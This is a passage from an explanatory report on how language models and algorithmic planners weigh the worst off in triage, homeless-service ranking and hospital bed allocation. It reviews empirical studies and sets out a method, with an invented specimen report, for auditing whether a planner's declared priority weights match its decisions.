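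This is weak evidence that the models neglect the worst off. The cases set justice against other values, such as the patient's own wishes, rather than equal division against need, so equality may dominate partly because the cases offered it more often. Zhao and colleagues also define equality by whether an expensive therapy takes too large a share of a limited budget. A planner could refuse a $2 million treatment on those grounds simply to do more good elsewhere.

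They also found that the GPT models' odds of putting the patient's autonomy first were 5.7 times as high when an individual was making the decision as when a committee was. But the individual and committee decisions came from different cases, so other differences between the cases may explain part of this. Before letting its triage committee consult a model, a hospital could easily test the model on the same case with only the decision-maker changed.

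### Values inferred from clinical choices

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, go further and estimate a numerical weight for each value. They wrote 50 dilemmas with two options each, and tagged every option as promoting, violating or not affecting four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. A tag counts as +1, −1 or 0. If Δ is the first option's tag minus the second's, then

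log-odds of choosing the first option = Σ wᵥΔᵥ

where wᵥ is the weight on value v. A decision-maker who keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, whatever else it sacrifices, gets a large weight on autonomy. Chandak and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 100%.

The study put each case ten times to each of 12 models and once to each of 25 American physicians. Eight models were within the physicians' range. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6 to 13% of their weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

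The models' answers were also far more uniform than the physicians'. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in the typical case, while in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Patients who dislike one doctor's priorities can ask for another doctor, but if a hospital uses one model for everybody, the same priorities apply to every patient.

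The weights are less certain than the choices, because when other physicians tagged the options again, the highest-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. Justice here also includes balancing individual and public goods, so a high weight on it does not show whether a model gives priority to the worst off. To measure that priority, researchers would need to vary how badly off two patients are while holding the possible gains fixed, which none of these three studies did.

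### Ranking households for homeless services

Housing agencies have to put hundreds of households in order, too many for a model to rank reliably at once. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had models compare two households at a time and combined the answers into a ranking. They used St. Louis records for 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, as well as data on 500 emergency patients. Comparing every pair of families would take 243,253 questions, so they used a random 40% of the pairs.

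Such answers can be inconsistent in two ways. A model may put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, so that no ranking fits. Or two runs of the whole procedure may produce different rankings. With a large number of households, the usual score for the first kind of consistency is close to

1 − 4c

where c is the share of all threesomes that form such a circle. Tossing a coin for every comparison would make a quarter of them circular and give a score of zero.

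Pokharel and colleagues tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Llama had the fewest circles in all four sets of records. Qwen gave the most stable rankings in all four but had the most circles in three. More comparisons made the rankings more stable but did not reduce the share of circles. An agency that checked only whether two runs agreed could therefore choose a model whose judgements often contradict one another. A family's place in the queue would then depend partly on how the software resolved the contradictions.

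Neither check shows whether the ranking is fair, since a model that always put the same kind of family last would pass both. Consistency also doesn't establish what the ranking is meant to achieve. Pokharel and colleagues note that policies often require agencies to put the most vulnerable first, while caseworkers are judged on outcomes that favour whoever would benefit most. If a prompt asks only which household is more urgent, the model is left to resolve this conflict between priority and total benefit.

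The three models have seven or eight billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Pokharel and colleagues ran them on their own machines because the records were sensitive, and many agencies would face the same restriction.

### Steering a model towards moral desert

Designers can try to replace a model's defaults with values they have chosen. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues tried this for battlefield triage in *ALIGN* (2025), with funding from the US military. Their software instructs the model to give high or low emphasis to one of six attributes: fairness, utilitarianism, risk aversion, following protocol, continuing to treat current patients, and moral desert. Someone who values moral desert favours patients with more moral merit, such as those hurt while helping others.

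They tested four language models on multiple-choice cases. Without the instruction, the models' answers matched the target about 50% of the time, as expected if they gave the same answer whether the target was high or low. With the instruction, the average rose to between 66% and 75%.

In one case, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without steering, the model chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When told to value moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first and cited that person's greater "moral merit". The steering worked as designed, but it gave the worse-off patient lower priority.

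A model that follows instructions well will also follow bad ones. Some of Yamin and colleagues' prompts described a needless referral as 100 times as bad as a missed emergency, which raises the probability of an emergency needed to justify going to hospital to 99%. The models that followed the safer ratios most closely also made fewer referrals when told to. Hosseini and colleagues found that models were reluctant to weigh blame, but this is not a dependable safeguard, because neither they nor Ravichandran and colleagues tested whether the reluctance persists when a model is instructed to weigh it. Protection has to come from controlling who may set the instructions and from recording each change.

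Ravichandran and colleagues' method is also too coarse to express a priority weight. It handles one attribute at a time, and "high emphasis" could mean a weight of 1.5 or 5. A prioritarian planner needs a number because it has to balance priority against total benefit.

### A written instruction or a separate optimiser

A designer who has chosen a weight can write it into the language model's prompt or keep it in a separate optimiser. In the second case, the model only reads the notes and estimates each patient's risk, and the optimiser applies the weight and the supply limits.

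Suppose there are two free urgent places and three patients, r is 5, and one patient is worse off and has double weight. An urgent place would do the same good for any patient who really has an emergency.

| Patient | Estimated chance of an emergency | Weight | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |
| Emil | 45% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Farah | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |

A model that judges each patient alone would refer all three, since all are above the 17% threshold, and someone else would have to turn one away. The optimiser gives the places to Dina and Farah. Anyone can see that Farah goes ahead of Emil because of her priority weight, and that a weight below 1.8 would not have been enough. A model given a written instruction instead might apply a lower weight than intended, as the Claude models did at extreme ratios, and staff would have to work out that weight from a run of its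 decisions.

The optimiser still depends on the model's estimates. If the model lowered Farah's estimate from 25% to 20% because a note called her a frequent visitor, her score would fall to 0.40 and Emil would get the place. The label would have cancelled the effect of her weight, even though the weight in the code was unchanged.

Yamin and colleagues found that most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often emergencies occurred. They propose setting the threshold using cases that local clinicians have reviewed. If one in six patients to whom a model assigns a 40% risk has an emergency, and risk rises with the estimate, the right threshold for r = 5 is 40% on that model's scale, not 17%. The hospital would have to recheck the threshold whenever it changed the model. A single threshold also can't correct estimates that are too low for young women but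 accurate for men.

A written instruction to a language model has an advantage over an optimiser when the optimiser has no field for an important fact. For example, a fixed formula will ignore a note that a patient lives alone on the tenth floor with a broken lift, but a language model can take it into account. Designers who use an optimiser can keep some of this flexibility by having a language model flag such facts for a clinician, who can then correct the inputs without changing the optimiser's weights.

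## Auditing whose losses a planner counts

An audit compares the priority weights that a planner's designers declared with the weights its decisions imply. Suppose a group of hospitals uses a planner to allocate intensive care beds in an epidemic. The planner predicts how many percentage points a bed would add to each patient's chance of survival, then multiplies this benefit by a priority weight. The weight is 1.4 for patients on income support, whom the designers treat as the worst off, and 1 for everyone else. An auditor could check it in seven steps:

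1. Obtain the written objective, the data and the decision logs.
2. Test pairs of cases that differ only in who is worse off.
3. Estimate the implied weight from many past decisions.
4. Compare predicted benefit with actual benefit in each group.
5. Vary the supply, the missing data and the strength of priority.
6. Compare the results with the declared weights.
7. Order a review if any result is outside a limit fixed in advance.

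### Records and paired cases

The logs must cover the patients who went without a bed, because nobody can infer a weight from those who got one alone. For each decision, the auditor needs the data available at the time, the predicted benefits, any constraints in force, the recommendation, what staff did and whether each patient survived.

In the simplest paired test, the auditor enters each patient's benefit by hand. The auditor sets one patient's gain at 50 points and lowers the gain of the other, who is on income support, until the planner reassigns the bed. If the planner gives her gain a weight of 1.4, she should keep the bed until her gain drops below about 35.7 points (50/1.4).

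That tests only the formula. To test the predictions too, the auditor can submit two medical records that are identical except that one is marked "income support", and let the planner estimate the benefits. If the mark lowers the estimate, the prediction offsets some of the priority that the weight adds. But this test misses errors that enter through other fields. For example, changing only a patient's recorded race would not reveal the bias that creatinine introduces into the SOFA score.

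### Estimating weights from past decisions

A group can rank highly because a policy values its members more or because they benefit more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, separate the two explanations for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and ranked poor households for cash transfers. Their model of the value of paying household i is

value = w(xᵢ) × (Σ βⱼΔvᵢⱼ + 1)

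Here Δvᵢⱼ is how much the transfer improves outcome j for household i, and βⱼ is the policy's weight on that outcome. The outcomes are consumption, children's sick days and missed school days. The 1 is the value of making the payment regardless of its effects, and w(xᵢ) is the priority weight, which depends on traits such as income and family size.

They first estimated the benefits from an experiment in 506 villages, 320 of which joined the programme in 1998 and 186 in 2000. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others. They then looked for the weights that made the actual ranking of 7,767 households most probable. In their model, the ranking is a series of draws, and a household's chance of being drawn next is e^value divided by the sum of e^value over all households not yet drawn.

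The table converts their estimates into multipliers, relative to a household without the trait.

| Trait | Weight if benefits are ignored | Weight once benefits are counted |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 |
| Half the income | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Poor and large families have extra weight on either measure. Indigenous households ranked much higher than others, but not as high as their larger benefits would justify under equal weights, so their implied weight is below 1. This last result is fragile, because the weight rises above 1 when Björkegren and colleagues measure consumption in pesos rather than logarithms, or use only who was eligible instead of the full ranking. In both cases, though, the weight is much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. The government's revised score of 2003 implies a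 weight of about 1.06.

The method needs some traits that affect how much a household benefits but not how much the policy values that household. Björkegren and colleagues used traits such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household. By comparing households that differ only in these traits, they could see how strongly the ranking responded to benefit. If officials did care about these traits, the estimates would mix up how much a household benefits with how much the policy values it.

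An audit can take place before a policy takes effect. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest in *The hidden values in government policy decisions* that a local charity could audit a proposed vaccine plan without officials' permission and take the results to a public hearing.

### From cash transfers to emergencies

The model is simpler if survival is the only outcome that counts. The auditor can then fix the outcome weights and estimate only the priority weights, without needing traits that affect benefit alone. For two groups, the auditor finds the point where the planner is equally likely to choose either patient. If the patient on income support would gain 71% as much as the other at that point, her implied weight is about 1.4 (1/0.71).

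Most other parts of the audit are harder for hospital beds than for PROGRESA. PROGRESA had one list, but patients compete only with others who need a bed at the same time, so the auditor has to compare patients within each decision. Officials could measure the benefit of PROGRESA's cash by making some villages wait two years for it, but no hospital would withhold beds to measure their benefit.

PROGRESA's transfers cost nearly the same for every household in the analysis, but hospital stays vary in length. Suppose a planner passes over a worse-off patient who would gain 50 points from 20 days in a bed, and gives the bed to two better-off patients who would each gain 30 points from 10 days. An auditor who ignores length of stay would compare her with only one of them and conclude that the planner gives her gains a weight below 0.6 (30/50) relative to theirs. If the auditor counts both patients,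 he can conclude only that the weight is below 1.2 (60/50). Spillovers cause a similar problem if they differ between groups, as when vaccinating a nurse also protects her patients.

Inverse optimisation is the matching technique for relief and evacuation planners, which choose whole plans. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes it as taking decisions as input and finding an objective that would make them optimal or nearly optimal. A single plan usually gives only a range of possible weights. In the flood with three plans, for instance, choosing plan B shows that the lower town's weight is between 1.33 and 2.

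An auditor can also mistake a planner's constraints for its values. *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (2018) notes that any solution on the boundary of a linear model's feasible region is optimal under some set of weights. If a weak bridge keeps heavy trucks from a village, an auditor who leaves the bridge out of the model can always find weights that explain the small deliveries, and will wrongly conclude that the planner gives less weight to the village's losses.

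### A low weight or a wrong prediction

Suppose a bed would raise one patient's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and another's by 50. The first is on income support, so her benefit is weighted by 1.4. Her score should be 56 (1.4 × 40), and she should get the bed. But the planner underestimates the benefit to patients like her by 30%. It predicts a gain of 28 points, which gives her a score of 39.2, so the other patient gets the bed. Her effective weight, meaning how much a point of actual benefit to her counts, is 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98.

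| Declared weight | Predicted benefit as a share of actual benefit | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 70% | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | 100% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.98 |

These three planners would make the same decisions in every case, so an auditor could not tell them apart by their decisions, however many were examined. The number of lives saved would not reveal the error either, because a planner with an effective weight of 0.98 is almost exactly utilitarian. Correcting its predictions would slightly reduce the number of survivors, since the intended priority would then take effect.

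Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, analyse the same problem in research on discrimination. Of 105 economics papers that tested for discrimination, they found only seven that also tested whether the decision-makers' beliefs were wrong. In their own experiment, people acting as employers offered American workers lower wages than Indian workers for answering questions, although the Americans did at least as well. When asked what they expected, the employers wrongly predicted that the Americans would do much worse. The usual analysis would have attributed the lower offers to prejudice. When the employers were told the true averages, they changed their offers in the direction expected from people correcting a mistake.

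Both remedies work for planners. If the logs contain the predicted benefits, the auditor can estimate the weight once from the planner's predictions, which gives 1.4, and once from the actual benefits, which gives 0.98. The ratio between the two estimates is the prediction error. The auditor can also replace the predictions with correct figures and run the planner again. If it still passes over patients on income support who should come first at a weight of 1.4, the fault is in the weight or a constraint. A language model may not record a prediction, but the auditor can ask for one in a separate conversation, as in the cost-ratio method.

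### Finding out the actual benefit

Nobody can directly observe how much a bed helps a patient, because each patient either gets one or does not. Hospitals can only compare similar patients with and without a bed. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studies a related problem of missing outcomes in New York City's courts, where only defendants whom a judge releases can fail to appear for trial. Rambachan proves that any pattern of decisions is compatible with accurate predictions if judges may value any trait of a defendant for its own sake, or if the missing outcomes could be anything.

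Rambachan identifies mistakes by assuming that some traits matter only for predicting the outcome. The courts also assign judges almost at random, which limits what the missing outcomes could be. On this basis, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. Hospitals might learn something similar from triage teams that differ in strictness, if chance determines which team sees a patient.

A lottery among patients whose scores are close to the cutoff provides better evidence, because the difference in survival between winners and losers estimates the average benefit of a bed for those patients. If the lottery is weighted, the auditor should compare only patients who had the same chance of winning. The result may not hold for patients far from the cutoff, but a small error is also least likely to change their treatment.

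The auditor then compares predicted with actual benefit. *Evaluating Treatment Benefit Predictors using Observational Data* (2024) defines predictions as calibrated if patients with a given predicted benefit gain that much on average. To check this, the auditor can sort patients into five bins by predicted benefit and compare the average predicted and actual benefit in each bin, as *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) describes.

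Doing this separately for each group is essential. If a fifth of patients are on income support and actual benefits are equal on average, underestimating their benefits by 30% lowers the average predicted benefit by only 6%. Measures of ranking can miss the error altogether. The c-for-benefit, a measure in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025), shows whether a model picks out the patients who benefit more. It would not change within the income-support group, because cutting every prediction by 30% leaves the patients in the same order.

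The main obstacle is small sample sizes. Suppose 60% of patients on income support survive with a bed and 20% survive without one, a difference of 40 percentage points. If the predicted difference was 28 points, the auditor would need about 220 such patients with a bed and 220 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Few hospitals will have that many in one emergency, so they may need to pool their results.

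It is better to correct the predictions than to compensate by raising the weight to 2 (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). If the weight is raised and someone later corrects the predictions, the effective weight will jump to 2. A higher weight also cannot help the hospital choose between two patients in the same group when it underestimates one more than the other.

### Varying supply, missing data and the weight

An audit from a quiet month may say little about a severe shortage. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, show that when two groups' average scores differ, the ratio between their chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to

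e^(t × ρ × Δ)

where t is the cutoff score, which rises as supply shrinks, ρ is how precisely the scores rank people, and Δ is the gap between the groups' averages. In their simulation, the gap is half a standard deviation. If there were enough for half the population, about 60% of one group and 40% of the other would be selected. With enough for only 5%, the shares are 7.4% and 2.6%, so the ratio has nearly doubled, from 1.5 to 2.8, although the gap is the same.

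Moon and colleagues conclude that bias audits are "necessary but insufficient", and that agencies should also report this ratio at several levels of supply. Reporting it is sensible, but a high ratio does not prove that anything is wrong. In their breast cancer data, the model selected Black patients about twice as often as White patients because it predicted a higher risk of death for them. A priority weight is also meant to create a difference. The auditor should therefore check whether the implied weight stays at 1.4 as supply shrinks, and leave officials to judge whether the ratio is acceptable. A more precise predictor can also raise the ratio, so a hospital that upgrades its predictor should repeat the audit even if the weights have not changed.

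The ratio between two categories' chances of getting a place can also rise while the difference falls. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict ranking with giving each category a fixed share of the supply. Suppose 100 people rank above 300 others. With 200 places, everyone in the first category gets one and a third of the second do, a difference of 67 percentage points and a ratio of 3. With 50 places, half of the first category and none of the second get one, so the difference falls to 50 points but the ratio becomes infinite. With fixed shares, the ratio would stay constant until one category had more places than people. Because the two measures can change in opposite directions under strict ranking, an auditor should report both.

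To test the effect of missing data, the auditor can take complete records, delete the fields that worse-off patients most often lack, and measure how much the predicted benefit changes. Sparse records matter most in a severe shortage, because a conservative predictor gives patients with little data an estimate near the average, which is too low to get them a bed when few are available.

Finally, the auditor reruns past decisions with the weight at 1, 1.4 and 2, or with α at zero, its declared value and twice that value. This shows how many decisions change with the setting, and how much total benefit is lost at each setting by giving priority to the worst off.

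### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint undoes a correct objective | Raising the weight changes nothing | Remove one constraint at a time and rerun |
| A proxy misses its target | The weight is right for the recorded group but not for people who are badly off | Interview a sample about their circumstances |
| The weight seldom changes a decision | Results with weights of 1 and 1.4 are almost identical | Check whether supply is ample or the scores are too coarse |
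| People never enter the data | A group's share of patients is well below its share of deaths | Compare with death registers and field surveys |
| Staff override the planner | The implied weight differs between recommendations and final decisions | Compare outcomes for the patients affected |

An imperfect proxy for poverty weakens a priority weight even when everything else works. Suppose the declared weight of 1.4 is applied to patients on income support, who include 70% of poor patients and 10% of other patients. The average weight is then 1.28 for poor patients and 1.04 for the others, so the effective weight on poverty is only 1.23 (1.28/1.04).

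The outcome a planner predicts can also be a bad proxy for need. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) warn that existing methods for correcting such proxies become unreliable when decisions affect outcomes. For example, a district that gets regular water deliveries will record little illness. A planner trained on those records could rate the district's need as low and stop the deliveries.

A weight that seldom changes a decision may be harmless. For example, if patients on income support already benefit most, they will come first at any weight of 1 or more. But the weight is a failure if officials have told the public that it protects these patients and it does not.

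Overrides are hard to judge because staff may have information the planner lacks. In Rambachan's study, automating only the decisions where judges made systematic mistakes did at least as well as leaving those decisions to the judges. Replacing the judges entirely could reduce expected social welfare by up to 25% in the worst case, depending on how one values the outcomes. A hospital should therefore look for the kinds of override that go wrong before restricting all overrides.

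### Limits that trigger review

Officials should set the limits before anyone sees the results, because people can always find a reason to accept a particular result. A limit on the effective weight should account for uncertainty. One reasonable rule is to order a review if the 95% interval for the effective weight excludes the declared weight. On its own, this rule would reward hospitals that collect little data, because a wide interval is unlikely to exclude the declared weight. A second rule should therefore require more data if the interval is too wide to distinguish the declared weight from 1.

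Running many checks will also produce false alarms. With 20 independent checks that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A review should therefore begin by repeating the check that raised the alarm on new data, unless the suspected error could lead to deaths in the meantime.

### A specimen report

Planner: Northgate Bed Planner (invented), version 3.2, six hospitals, 1 January to 31 March.

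Cases: 3,000 patients, of whom 600 were on income support, and 1,800 beds.

Declared weight: 1.4 for patients on income support and 1 for everyone else.

The figures for actual benefits come from lotteries among patients near the cutoff. Among patients on income support, 78 of 130 survived with a bed and 24 of 120 survived without one. Among other patients, 260 of 400 survived with a bed and 95 of 380 survived without one.

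Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Check | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, with benefits entered by hand | Weight of 1.40 | 1.35 to 1.45 | Pass |
| Implied weight, using the planner's predictions | 1.39 (1.33 to 1.45) | Interval includes 1.4 | Pass |
| Benefit to patients on income support | Predicted 28 points, actual 40 (29 to 51) | Interval includes prediction | Review |
| Benefit to other patients | Predicted 40 points, actual 40 (34 to 46) | Interval includes prediction | Pass |
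| Effective weight | 0.98 (0.71 to 1.35) | Interval includes 1.4 | Review |
| Earlier test results deleted | Predicted benefit falls by 9 points | At most 3 points | Review |
| Beds cut from 60% to 20% of patients | Chance of a bed on income support, relative to others, falls from 0.94 to 0.85 | None; for officials to judge | Reported |
| Weight set to 1 | 102 beds change hands | At least 18 | Pass |
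| 60 km transfer limit removed | 6 beds change hands | At most 18 | Pass |
| Weight reaching people in poverty | 1.23 | At least 1.2 | Pass |
| People missing from the data | Income support: 20% of patients, 28% of deaths outside hospital | Gap of at most 5 points | Review |
| Staff overrides | 30 patients on income support lost a bed, 14 gained one | Net change of at most 10 | Review |

The formula applies the declared weight of 1.4 to the losses of patients on income support, but the planner underestimates their benefit by about 30%, so their losses count about as much as anyone else's. Earlier test results are missing for 31% of these patients, which explains roughly 3 points of the 12-point underestimate. The cause of the rest is unknown.

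If the predictions were corrected, the planner would recommend beds for 432 patients on income support instead of 342. A bed would raise the chance of survival by an average of 34 percentage points for the 90 patients who gained one, but it would have raised it by 40 points for the 90 who lost one, so about five fewer people would survive.

The recommended action is to recalibrate the predictions within seven days and keep the weight at 1.4. A clinician from outside the six hospitals will review the 30 overrides that took beds from patients on income support. The public health department will find out why so many people on income support died without reaching a hospital. The audit will be repeated after recalibration, and again if there are beds for fewer than 40% of patients.
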